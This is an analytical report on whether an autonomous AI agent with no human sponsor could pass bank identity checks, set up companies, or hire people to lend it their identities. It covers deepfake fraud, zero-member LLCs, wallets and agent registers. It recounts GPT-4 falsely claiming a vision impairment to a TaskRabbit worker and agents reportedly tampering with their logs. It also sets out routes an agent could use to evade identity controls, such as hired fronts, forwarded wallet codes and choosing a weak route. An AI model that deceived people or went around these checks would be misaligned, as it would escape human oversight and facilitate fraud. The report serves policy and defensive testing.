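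Checking official records would have helped most in the Hong Kong cases. The city plans to let banks read the chip in an identity card through the customer's phone and compare the data with the Immigration Department's records in real time. It intends to start testing this for remote account opening before the end of 2026. The check runs through a government app with 4.5 million registered users, and registration is voluntary, so banks will need another procedure for everyone else. Fraudsters could then concentrate on that procedure. (Wallets that replace the photographed document altogether are covered in "Digital identity wallets".)

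Banks can also catch a forgery after the account is open. According to FinCEN, they often discover AI-made documents when they review an application again, sometimes because the same face appears in an online gallery of generated portraits. Other warning signs include similar accounts that seem to act together, a login from an unexpected place, and money that leaves as soon as it arrives. Honest customers show these signs too. A migrant worker might send his wages abroad on payday, for example, and if the bank froze his account, he could be unable to pay his rent.

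An agent might trigger fewer of these alarms than a money launderer would. If it received modest payments and bought a few dollars' worth of computing power each day, its account would look fairly ordinary. Rechecking its documents would be more likely to expose it than monitoring its payments would.

### What criminals supply that agents may lack

Criminals pass identity checks with AI-generated images, and agents can use the same image generators. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that an agent will fail, as in the 2025 test, because it can't produce a convincing picture of a card. This doesn't establish that agents can pass, though, because the picture was only one of the things the criminals had.

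They also used real people's identities. The two later Hong Kong groups used lost cards, and the earlier one used eight stolen cards. An agent with cryptocurrency might be able to buy stolen personal data on the criminal marketplaces Europol describes, which also sell bank accounts that are already open. The agent would need some skill in avoiding swindlers, because the administrators of these marketplaces often disappear with their users' funds.

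The human face is harder to replace. Members of the Hong Kong groups used their own faces in the deception, and in all 72 of Firc and colleagues' attacks a volunteer followed the instructions on camera while software changed the face. Even then, nearly all the attacks failed. An agent on its own would need software to generate the whole performance, in the right order and on time. Genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to complete each instruction, and the attackers took 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the tool. A language model that has to read the instruction and direct a video generator could easily be slower, although nobody seems to have measured it. The agent avoids this problem where a bank accepts a single still selfie.

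Phones and phone numbers are a physical obstacle for AI agents, but people rent them out. According to Europol, seven Latvians ran at least 1,200 devices with 40,000 SIM cards and offered the numbers to criminals. Their customers created more than 49 million online accounts before police arrested the group in October 2025. An agent could use such a service as easily as a person could, and might need nothing else to open an account that requires only a phone code. But a rented number doesn't satisfy a bank that requires a signed statement from a genuine phone, so somebody would have to keep a real phone connected.

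Agents may be more persistent than human fraudsters, because they don't get bored by forms and can't go to prison. Besides its 20 applications with AI-generated images, the first Hong Kong group made 124 others, for loans and accounts at 20 firms, between September 2022 and July 2023. If an agent could match the 2.8% success rate in Firc and colleagues' experiment, it would have about an even chance of at least one success in 25 attempts, assuming the attempts were independent. Shufti's success in linking related applications suggests that they often wouldn't be. The agent would also have to work out why it had failed and correct that, while still paying its running costs.

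So criminals' success with deepfakes doesn't show that an unsponsored agent could succeed, though it does make success more likely at the weakest banks, which accept photographs and a still selfie from any device and have no official records to check. An agent that had bought a real person's data might already get through occasionally at these banks. The available evidence suggests that it would nearly always fail a live test in a bank's own app without a person's help. Europol still describes criminals' use of AI that can plan and act autonomously as "a developing driver", and it reports no case of an agent opening a bank account alone.

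A bank that already hires security experts to attack its own systems could fairly easily test what stops an AI agent from passing its identity checks. The experts could let an agent apply with nothing, then add a consenting volunteer's identity data, then an approved phone, and finally the volunteer's face. The addition that raised the pass rate most would show what the barrier mainly consists of, which a single attempt by a human team with everything provided at the start would not show.

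Criminals don't rely on forged identities for most of their money. In the second of the 2025 cases, the 19 deepfake accounts and related loan and credit-card applications involved about HK$220,000, according to the Hong Kong Government. The same operation uncovered more than HK$190 million that had passed through stooge accounts held by real people. An AI agent may also find it easier to borrow a willing person's identity than to invent one.

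## Companies and hired people as sources of legal identity

Defences against forgery don't stop an agent that acts through a properly registered company, or through a person who shows the bank their own face and passport and then does what the agent asks. Both routes depend on people, though the company route needs them at fewer steps.

### Companies under an algorithm's control

A registered company already has a legal identity, and American states let the founders of a limited liability company (LLC) write most of its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) argues that a company with no members could serve as a legal structure for autonomous software. A founder writes an agreement that binds the company to whatever a program decides, then resigns as its only member. The company still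 exists, so the program can in effect own things and make contracts through it, even though no law recognises the program itself.

The model law many states have copied dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern's later version avoids this by using two companies. The founder sets up LLCs A and B with identical operating agreements, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, and neither has a human member.

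LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that an algorithm could control a company and finds this alarming. He argues that companies without human controllers greatly increase the threat from AI, because a company gives an algorithm an identity that conceals what it is. He also doubts that governments could prevent such companies, because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company banned by one government can move to another that wants its fees.

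In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects several versions of the usual objection that courts would find some way to stop a company with no members. Two of these are that judges would fear a robot takeover and that they would insist law exists to promote human rights. In a shorter piece for Oxford's law faculty, he asks whether such a company really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. He adds that courts generally judge a company's internal organisation by the law of the place that registered it, so one permissive jurisdiction may be enough. No court seems to have ruled on a company with no members, so both sides are still predicting what judges would do.

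Even if Bayern is right, his method requires a human founder to set up the companies and then deliberately withdraw from them. An agent would need such a person only once, and after that it could be unsponsored and still have a valid company.

### What a company needs from a person

Registration itself is a weak check. American registries generally don't verify who signed and filed the short form that creates a company. The company also needs a registered agent, a person or firm with an in-state address that accepts legal papers on its behalf, but firms sell this service cheaply.

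The next two steps are harder to do without a person. An application for a federal tax number must name an individual who controls the company. When the company opens a bank account, the bank must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one individual with significant control over it. Bayern's pair of companies would have no human owner to report but would still have to name a human in control.

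Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the process. But agents can do most of the paperwork. Meow, which sells banking services, describes the procedure in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*. The customer's agent supplies the type of company, the state, a name and the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns it), and Meow verifies identity through another company, Plaid. Meow says the LLC, a bank account and a corporate card are ready 15 minutes later. It recommends that the customer's own company own all of the agent's LLC.

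Griffin (2026), a technology commentator, describes an agent called Manfred that formed a company, got a tax number and opened a bank account. Its developer says it can also convert cryptocurrency into money in that account. But Griffin points out that a human developer is behind it. Manfred is therefore good evidence that an agent can fill in the forms, but no evidence that a bank would accept a company with no person behind it.

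### Who has to disclose an owner

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most American companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025, little more than a year after reporting began, FinCEN exempted domestic companies. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already filed. Only certain companies formed abroad must still report, and they needn't name American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The Act is still law, so a later administration could write a stricter rule.

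Britain, by contrast, requires every company to have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity with the state.

The American exemption removes little that would have stopped an agent. An agent that had hired somebody to pose as the owner would have reported that person, and banks must still identify owners under a separate rule. Investigators lose more, because a complete register would have let them notice one person listed as the owner of hundreds of unrelated companies.

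### Laws for and against AI-run companies

Idaho ruled out legal identity for AI systems in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which opposes such laws, counts bills in 12 states since 2022. Tennessee's position is unclear. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed such a bill, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June.

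Banning legal personhood for AI doesn't by itself prevent Bayern's arrangement, in which software controls a company that is the legal person. Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, for example, excludes AI systems from its definition of a person but still includes any entity that state law recognises as one. Ohio is considering a ban on AI managers, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. Such a ban would do more to prevent the arrangement, but it might not apply to companies registered in other states.

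Delaware may let an AI agent manage a company's daily affairs. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe the proposed "artificial intelligence company" in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Such a company could hold property, take on debts and go to court in its own name, but it could not run a bank. Nay founded Norm Ai, which turns laws into instructions for AI systems.

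The draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would exclude AI agents that have no sponsor. An applicant must already be a Delaware entity and must become the new company's sole member. It must also name an individual as its contact, prove it has enough capital, and swear that it can shut the agent down. A committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice then decides whether to admit it to a 30-month trial. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that the bill is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

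Most of the criticism concerns liability. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. The law firm Fasken raises a problem about control. Officials would supervise the agent partly through its activity logs, but agents in recent security incidents have reportedly tampered with such records.

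Fasken also notes that company fees and taxes bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Texas and Nevada are competing for the business. LoPucki expected this kind of competition to weaken controls. But so far, the proposals keep a human or an existing company responsible. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill that would make human shareholders optional but still require a human to answer for the company's debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). *How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes an "A-corp" that AIs would run and humans would own, so that each AI's actions can be traced to a person.

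### People who front for others

Criminals who can't use their own names have long paid to use other people's. A money mule moves stolen money through their own bank account, and a nominee director signs for a company that someone else controls. Europol's 2023 campaign identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters, about 23 mules per recruiter. In 2012 the *Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found 28 people serving as nominee directors of more than 21,500 companies, roughly 770 each. An AI agent that found one willing director might therefore get many companies, although a bank could become suspicious when the same name kept appearing.

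Official counts like Europol's don't show what mules earn or how long their accounts last. Some evidence on price comes from RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents can hire people. It claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 job offers publicly visible on 20 February, and two people independently classified them. Several concerned accounts or identities.

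| Task | Pay offered per person | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Create Google email and phone accounts | $12 to $15 | 87 and 8, for two offers |
| Open a verified account on a financial platform | $150 | 35 |
| Register with a cryptocurrency exchange and pass its KYC check | $3 to $5, in tokens | Not given |
| Help with a one-time login code | $60 | 79 |
| Pose as someone else in job interviews and meetings | $60 an hour | 72, for a related offer |

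Few of these offers led to a recorded hire, and posters across the site filled only a tiny share of the places they advertised. One of the researchers took up a harmless offer to follow an Instagram page, sent proof, and never heard back or received payment. So $150 may not be the going rate for a bank account, and some of the 35 applicants might have backed out once they understood the job. But the offer was on the open web, and the poster needed no criminal contacts to find 35 interested people.

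At the invented yield of $10 a day used earlier, a $150 account would have to last more than 15 days to pay for itself. An agent that needed 24 accounts a year, as in the earlier example, would have to find about 24 people and pay them a total of $3,600. That would add about 40% to the running costs of an agent that spends a dollar an hour.

### Agents that hire people

The best-known case of an AI system recruiting a person dates from 2023. During pre-release tests, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model with some of the steps, so the case was sponsored. The worker supplied only proof of being human, not a legal identity.

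RentAHuman comes closer to a task that requires a person's legal identity. Of the 303 offers, 99 arrived through channels meant for software, including all five offers in a group that asked people to register on cryptocurrency or financial platforms through referral links and pass a KYC check. But the poster apparently wanted the referral bonus, and the worker would have opened the account in their own name.

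It is also unclear whether an agent decided to post any of these offers, because a person can use a software channel too. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the fraudulent account offers they could assess to human operators. They found only suggestive evidence that agents acted on their own, such as an account called "Cursor Agent" that posted programming subtasks, possibly without its developer's knowledge. According to JURIST, the agents on the site usually work for a company or a developer. There appears to be no documented case of an unsponsored agent hiring someone to pass a KYC check.

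Applicants may not know who they are working for. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 offers, including some posted through the software channels. A worker who would refuse to open an account for an AI might open one for an employer who seemed to be human.

### Access to willing people

An agent that holds cryptocurrency could pay people to use their accounts on its behalf instead of handing them over. It could pay a person in tokens to rent a server, or to convert the tokens into dollars through their own exchange account and pay a supplier. The exchange would see only a verified customer selling tokens. Thirteen of the RentAHuman offers were priced in cryptocurrency, and workers can list a wallet address on their profile.

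The agent would have to trust that person with its money. The account legally belongs to the person who opened it, and they can empty it or stop answering messages. A criminal gang can threaten a money mule who does this, but an agent would have trouble carrying out a threat, and without a legal identity it can't sue. It could limit its losses by keeping balances small and using several people, but it would have to recruit more of them. A company could sue in its own name if somebody hired a lawyer for it.

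Others can also intervene during recruitment. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 offers with one false alarm and caught all eight that sought accounts in bulk. They acknowledge that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording an offer. A person whom banks have identified as a mule may also struggle to open another account, so the agent has to keep finding new people.

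For an agent that can pay, the identity barrier therefore depends largely on how many people will lend their names, what they charge, and how often they keep the money. Testing whether a model can forge an identity card measures none of these. Better forgery detection doesn't reduce the number of willing people, and it gives agents more reason to look for them. Even Hong Kong's planned chip check would not stop a stooge who applies with a genuine card and a face that matches it.

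## Digital identity wallets

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds credentials issued by a state or other authority and presents them with cryptographic proof. The bank checks the credential's signature, so an AI agent can't pass by generating a perfect picture of a passport. EU countries must offer these wallets by 24 December 2026. Wallets could make identity checks much harder for agents to pass, unless banks keep accepting photographs of documents from customers without a wallet.

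### From enrolment to verification

Suppose Marta wants to use a digital identity wallet to open a bank account. She first enrols with the authority that issues her credential, perhaps by letting her phone read the chip in her identity card and entering the card's PIN. The wallet creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in secure hardware, either in the phone or on a server that only her phone can activate. The authority then signs a credential containing her details and the matching public key, which ties the credential to that hardware.

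When Marta applies for the account, the bank sends the wallet a list of the details it wants and a random number it has never used before. The wallet verifies who is asking and shows her the bank's name and the list. She approves with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN. The wallet sends back the details with the authority's signature and signs the random number with her private key.

The bank checks the authority's signature against a published key and confirms that nobody has revoked the credential. It then uses the public key inside the credential to check the signature on the random number. Only the hardware holding the private key could have produced that signature. A copy of one of Marta's earlier replies would fail because it would contain a signature on a different number.

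The wallet can also withhold details. The Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) gives the example of a customer who proves that she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth. In one common method, the authority combines each detail with its own random number, computes a hash (a short code that nobody can reverse), and signs the list of hashes. To reveal the customer's nationality, the wallet sends it to the bank with its random number, and the bank recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the signed list. Without the random numbers, a shop could find a customer's date of birth by hashing all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and comparing the results with the list.

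An agent can't produce the authority's signature, so it can't invent a person or replace the photograph on a real person's credential the way the Hong Kong fraudsters did with lost cards. Injecting false video doesn't help, because the bank doesn't judge video. If the authority protects its keys and the bank checks credentials properly, almost no forged ones should pass.

### Enrolment, recovery and borrowed phones

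The authority still has to establish who Marta is before it signs anything. The EU's wallet law (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) requires wallets to meet the highest of three assurance levels, "high". But people can enrol remotely with an electronic identity at the middle level, "substantial", if they pass additional checks that raise the total to "high". If one of those checks is a face video, a deepfake could defeat it, and every bank that accepts the wallet would then trust the false credential. But an authority can make a single enrolment check much stricter than the check at a typical bank.

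A weak recovery process can defeat strict enrolment checks. Marta's private key can't leave its hardware, so if she loses a phone that holds the key, the authority has to issue a new credential for her next phone. If it checks only a code sent by text message, anyone who has taken over her phone number can get a credential in her name.

A thief who has Marta's unlocked phone still needs her fingerprint or PIN, but a person who willingly lends a wallet can supply both. The last section described an offer of $150 on RentAHuman for a verified account on a financial platform. A wallet makes that job quicker. An AI agent can start the application on its own server, copy the QR code that the bank displays for customers using a computer, and send it to the hired person, who scans it and approves the request on their own phone.

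An agent could also send the code to a stranger and claim it confirms a parcel delivery. The wallet would show the bank's name, but people don't always read such screens. Some newer designs check whether the phone is near the computer that displays the code, so simply forwarding the code doesn't work.

Under the EU law, wallets keep a log of every transaction for the user, so a victim can discover the misuse by checking it. The same law prevents the authority from tracking where people use their credentials, so the authority would not notice if a hired person opened accounts at 24 banks in a year. The banks could still detect this by comparing records, since each would learn the person's name.

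### The easiest accepted route

An agent can avoid the wallet if the bank also accepts another identity check. In an invented example, a forger succeeds 0.01% of the time against a wallet and 4% of the time against a check of a photographed document and a selfie. Averaging the two rates by how many customers use each route assumes that forgers choose between the routes in the same proportions as honest customers.

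| What the bank accepts | Average pass rate | Pass rate for a forger who picks the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 4% | 4% |
| Wallets (90% of customers) and photographs (10%) | 0.41% | 4% |
| Wallets only | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Adding the wallet cuts the average pass rate by about 90% but doesn't change the agent's chances of passing. If a bank reported how many customers had moved to wallets, that figure would reflect the behavior of its honest customers.

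Wallets can still help indirectly, because fewer people then apply with a photograph. If 100,000 people apply that way and a human reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 16,700 hours. If 90,000 of them use wallets instead, the remaining reviews take about 1,700 hours. A bank could also restrict accounts opened with a photograph. A spending limit that halved an account's yield would reduce an agent's gains as much as closing the account in half the time.

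### Europe in December 2026

The wallet law gave member states 24 months from when its first detailed rules took effect. Mondaq's *The European Digital Identity Wallet Now Has A Timetable* gives that date as 24 December 2024, so the deadline is 24 December 2026. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, expects practically no country to meet it.

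Italy opened its IT-Wallet to all residents on 23 November, when Denmark and France were the only other EU countries with live wallets, according to Biometric Update's *Italy opens digital ID wallet to public with legally valid driving licenses*. A month earlier, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) had listed Italy, Denmark and Greece as ready to launch, with six countries in beta and 17 still developing their wallets. The lists differ partly because countries disagree about what counts as a launch. Denmark's app, for instance, doesn't yet offer all the functions of an EU wallet, according to *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker run by a wallet vendor.

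The law requires independent certification, and in November the European Commission's register listed no certified national wallet. Jon Ølnes of the identity company Signicat said in Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* that certification might not be complete until late 2027. Latvia expects a first version in early 2027 and a fully certified one around the end of that year, according to bb.lv's *Цифровые документы в телефоне откладываются* (2026). Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027, nine days after the deadline.

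Enrolment figures are mostly for earlier apps. Thirteen million Italians have activated the document feature that preceded IT-Wallet, and Poland's mObywatel, which the government plans to upgrade, has nearly 10 million users. These people already keep official documents on a phone, but they have to move to the new wallet before a bank elsewhere in the EU can rely on it.

Using a wallet in another country may be difficult at first. In one round of tests described by Biometric Update, 74% of 570 trials between different participants' systems succeeded, but only 44% of 101 trials against the Commission's reference software did.

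A year later, by 24 December 2027, banks, telecom companies and other firms that must use strong login checks have to accept a wallet if the customer asks to use one. Very large online platforms that require users to log in have a similar duty, while micro and small firms are exempt. Businesses that want to accept wallets must first register and declare what data they will request. In October, El Español reported that the Commission's list of trusted businesses was empty. A speaker at a technology conference in Riga said few people want a wallet until there are places to use it, but few businesses will prepare to accept wallets until people have them.

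The law does little to extend identity checks to sellers of computing power. A business that accepts wallets must accept a pseudonym unless it is legally required to identify the customer. A cloud company with no such duty could therefore receive a valid reply from a wallet without learning the customer's name. This protects ordinary users from having to identify themselves everywhere, but it also leaves the routes to servers described in earlier sections largely unchanged.

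### European banks after July 2027

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027, five months before banks have to accept wallets. Its Article 22, reproduced in Springlex's *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (2024), allows a bank to verify a customer with either an identity document or electronic identification at the "substantial" or "high" level, without ranking the two.

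The detailed standards under the regulation may rank electronic identification above documents for remote checks. In February 2026, AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, published a draft that would require banks to use electronic identification for remote customers (Springlex, *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis*, 2026). A bank could accept a document remotely only if electronic identification was unavailable or the customer could not reasonably be expected to provide it, and the bank would have to be able to justify the exception to its supervisor.

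Banks and identity companies objected to the draft for opposite reasons. EBF (2026), which represents European banks, objected that it would in practice create a hierarchy absent from the regulation. IDnow, which sells electronic identity services, argued in *AMLA rewrites AML rules* that the document route would leave a security gap and that the regulation doesn't permit it for remote customers. IDnow is right about the security gap, because the easiest route determines how strong the check is. Its legal claim is doubtful, since Article 22 lists documents as an option without limiting them to customers who appear in person.

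AMLA sent a final version of the standards to the Commission on 30 September 2026. Biometric Update's *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* describes other digital methods as a case-by-case exception for customers who can use neither a physical document nor electronic identification. That summary does not make clear whether a bank may treat a photographed passport as an equal alternative. It is also uncertain whether the standards will start to apply on the same date as the regulation. According to National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements*, they should apply six months after they enter into force, so they would have to enter into force by 10 January 2027 to meet that date.

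Even a strict ranking would depend on how banks decide whether someone has a wallet. An agent with a forged passport could claim to be a person without a wallet. The bank could reject the claim if nearly everyone in that person's country had electronic identification, but the agent could choose a nationality for which the claim was plausible. Because Europe's launch is uneven, the claim will remain plausible for some EU nationalities for some time, as it will for every nationality outside the EU.

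The electronic route may vary in strength too. In Principle's *Remote onboarding of new customers*, a Polish law firm's analysis, points out that neither the regulation nor the draft standards require the electronic identity to come from a scheme that a government has formally notified to the rest of the EU. Notification lets other countries examine a scheme. Without it, banks need some other way to confirm that a scheme meets the assurance level it claims.

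Objections about exclusion make it hard to close the photo route. The recitals to AMLA's February draft, in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, mention homeless people and migrants who have no residence permit but cannot be sent home. To avoid shutting these customers out of banking, the draft lets banks obtain their information by other credible means. The wallet law goes further. It makes wallets voluntary, forbids putting people without one at a disadvantage, and requires other existing means of identification to remain available.

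Banks could still stop accepting photographs, though. A bank could ask customers without a wallet to visit a branch, where an AI agent would have to hire someone to appear. Somebody who lives far from the branch could reasonably call this requirement a disadvantage, and a court might agree. Online-only banks, whose quick sign-up already attracts fraudsters, have no branches and so couldn't use this alternative.

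Banks also need another way to check identity in case the wallets fail. If a breach affects the reliability of a country's wallets, that country must suspend them, and must withdraw them if it hasn't fixed the problem within three months. Millions of honest customers might then need the older checks at once, which is when an AI agent using those checks would be hardest to notice.

### The United States, Britain and India

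American states issue mobile driving licences, which work much like the credential in Marta's wallet. By the end of 2025, roughly 20 states offered one, and airport security accepted them at more than 250 airports. The international standard for showing one in person dates from 2021, and the specification for presenting one to a website followed in 2024. Airport acceptance is therefore a poor guide to how many banks accept the licences online.

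The federal identity guidelines, revised by the standards agency NIST in July 2025, cover wallets and require defences against injected images. They bind federal agencies and the contractors that verify identities for them. Banks follow a separate rule that lets them choose between documents and other evidence, and no federal deadline obliges them to accept a mobile licence. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to encourage digital identity documents, but President Trump cancelled that part of the order five months later. American banks can therefore decide whether and when to adopt the stronger check and stop accepting photographed licences.

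Political opposition can keep other ways of proving identity available, as it did in Britain. In September 2025 the government announced that anyone starting a job would need a digital identity. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, many of them worried about surveillance or about people without smartphones, and in January 2026 the government dropped the requirement. A 2025 law set up a public register of private identity services that meet official standards. Banks can choose whether to use those services.

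India's system, Aadhaar, has issued more than 1.4 billion identity numbers. It uses a central database, whereas the EU's system uses signed credentials stored on people's phones. A bank sends the customer's number to the database with a fingerprint, a face scan or a code from the customer's phone, and receives confirmation or the customer's details. A generated picture of an Aadhaar card would not pass this check either. But criminals have copied fingerprints in silicone to withdraw other people's money, and labourers with worn fingertips have had trouble proving who they are. In 2018 India's Supreme Court stopped the government from making people link their bank accounts to Aadhaar, partly on privacy grounds, so banks there also keep other ways to verify customers.

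India usefully restricts accounts opened with a weaker identity check. If a customer opens an account remotely with only a code from their phone, the central bank's rules, as of 2025, limit deposits to 200,000 rupees (a little over $2,000) a year and require a fuller check within 12 months. An agent that spent $730 a month on computing power would reach the limit in about three months, and could continue only by finding another person's number and phone.

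### Delegating a wallet to an agent

Marta may want her agent to open accounts and sign contracts while she is asleep. EU law makes this difficult through the wallet itself. She must be able to present her data under her "sole control", and an implementing regulation bars the wallet from performing its main functions until it has authenticated her. An agent therefore can't have its own access. The regulation doesn't specify whether Marta can authenticate once and let the wallet answer several requests.

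Wallet designs are usually stricter than this minimum. The Commission's technical framework for developers has required the user's approval before a wallet releases any data, at least in versions up to 2025. Apple's wallet requires a face, fingerprint or passcode check when Americans present a mobile licence. In practice, a person has to approve each use, and none of these designs appears to let a holder issue a limited copy of a credential to software.

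But Marta could delegate by signing a document. EU wallets must be able to produce qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal effect as handwritten ones. She could sign a statement that the agent with a certain public key may rent servers for up to €500 a month until 31 March. The agent would show a provider the statement and use its own private key to sign a random number from the provider. The provider would then know that Marta had authorised this agent, even though she had acted only once, perhaps weeks earlier. AP2's open mandates already work this way for shopping.

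No EU rule obliges anyone to accept such a statement, and a bank would probably want more. The anti-money-laundering regulation requires it to identify the customer and any person acting for the customer. An agent isn't a person in law, so the bank would presumably treat Marta as the customer and ask her to use the wallet herself when the account opens. Delegation would matter more afterwards, when the agent makes payments, and at businesses with no duty to identify anybody. (Estonia's agent code comes up in "Agent registration and know-your-agent checks".)

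If signed statements became common, a single approval in its owner's wallet could let a sponsored agent satisfy dozens of providers, which would remove most of the remaining inconvenience of identity checks. Once enough legitimate agents carried such statements, a provider could turn away agents without one and lose few legitimate customers. An unsponsored agent has nobody to sign for it and can't forge the signature, so it would lose access to services that currently require only an email address and a payment.

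Requiring a gesture for every use could backfire. Owners who wanted their agents to work overnight would give them passwords instead, and providers would have to keep admitting agents that carried no proof of a sponsor. Frequent requests also make people careless, and someone who approves 40 a day is unlikely to read the later ones.

Delegation creates a new way for an agent to keep its authority after the person it acts for has died. If Marta died in January, her agent could keep renting servers until her statement expired on 31 March, and so could any copies of the agent that shared its private key. EU countries must be able to revoke the wallet of someone who has died. A provider that checked the wallet's status every time the agent spent money could stop the agent once the revocation was recorded, but one that checked only when it first received the statement would keep serving the agent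 until the statement expired.

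## Agent registration and know-your-agent checks

A provider can use a signed statement like Marta's to learn whom an agent acts for, but only if the agent presents it. Governments and companies are now building other ways to connect agents with the people responsible for them, and these schemes are easy to confuse. New York is registering the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Estonia plans to register individual agents along with their owners. Banks are trying to detect agents that log in as customers without disclosing that they are agents.

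Detection matters most for an unsponsored agent seeking money or compute, because nobody will register such an agent and it gains nothing by identifying itself. A register of agents would affect it only if businesses turned away unlisted agents, and a register of developers would hardly affect it at all.

### New York's register of developers

New York opened its registration portal in November 2026. The Paypers (2026) reports that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop frontier AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect the same day, requires these companies to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

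A bank can't use this register to find out who runs an unfamiliar agent, because the register lists developers, not their agents. The duty to report incidents could help more. If an agent escaped from a registered developer and this counted as a critical safety incident, the state would hear of it within three days and could warn banks and cloud companies. California gives developers 15 days to report. Neither deadline helps with an agent that someone runs on downloaded weights, since the developer may never learn that the agent exists.

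### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal said that Estonia would be the first country to create digital identities for AI agents. The problem he wanted to solve, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), is that people who use an agent for official business may have to give it access to everything they can do themselves. If the agent had its own identity, its owner could allow it only to view data, for example, or to act within a financial limit.

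Michal called this identity an "AI personal identification code", after the number that identifies each Estonian resident, which made it sound as if the state would treat agents as people. The attorney Peeter P. Mõtsküla objected that agents "need collars, not passports". By September the plan had changed. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reports that Anni Lehari, who leads a state-funded project on agents, called the announcement a communications tactic. She said agents would get no personal codes and people would remain responsible for what their agents did.

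*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an "agent code". Before the approval, ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* described a version in which the code belongs to the person and the agent gets no identity of its own. A central database would show which agent was acting for whom. At first, only private individuals will be able to register agents, and only one each. An earlier plan let companies register agents and let one person register several.

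Suppose an agent files a tax return for its owner, Jaan. Today the tax office may see only Jaan. With an agent code, it could see that software had filed the return for him. ERR News mentions a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity who has Claude deal with the tax board and manage his bank accounts. He steps in only occasionally, to enter codes in a login app.

The limit of one agent per person could make hired names less useful. The nominee directors described earlier fronted for about 770 companies each, while a hired Estonian could lend their name to only one registered agent. But if an agent could copy whatever it uses to prove that it holds the code, a hundred copies could share one registration. Estonia has not yet chosen the technology that will determine whether this is possible.

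Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, made this gap its main objection. It sent the government 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Arne Ansper, its development manager, argues that a registered code is no use by itself because it doesn't prove who is using it. Estonians prove who they are with an ID card and PIN codes, or with an equally secure phone app. An agent would need its own equally strong way to log in and sign documents. If the state gave agents a weaker tool, and Jaan used it to delegate all his powers, an attacker who defeated that tool could do everything Jaan can do.

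Letting the agent use Jaan's own card wouldn't solve the problem either. In the ERR interview *Cybernetica arendusjuht*, Ansper considers a person with two accounts in one system, a full one for himself and a restricted one for his agent. If the same card opens both, the agent can choose either account, and Ansper expects that sooner or later it would choose the full one. With a separate key that opens only the restricted account, the agent couldn't make that choice.

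Ansper also doubts that the country needs a register. Each organisation could issue its own limited accounts to agents, and technology from the EU's digital identity wallets could carry permissions without a central database. But a register would let a business that has never dealt with Jaan look up whom his agent works for.

Liina Vahtras, the economic affairs minister, replied that registration would be voluntary and would not require people or service providers to do anything. She wants the law in place before the technology because, in her experience, the need to change laws often holds up innovation. She said that if the technical working group finds that giving agents their own means of logging in and signing is too complicated or expensive, nothing will happen and the state will have spent very little.

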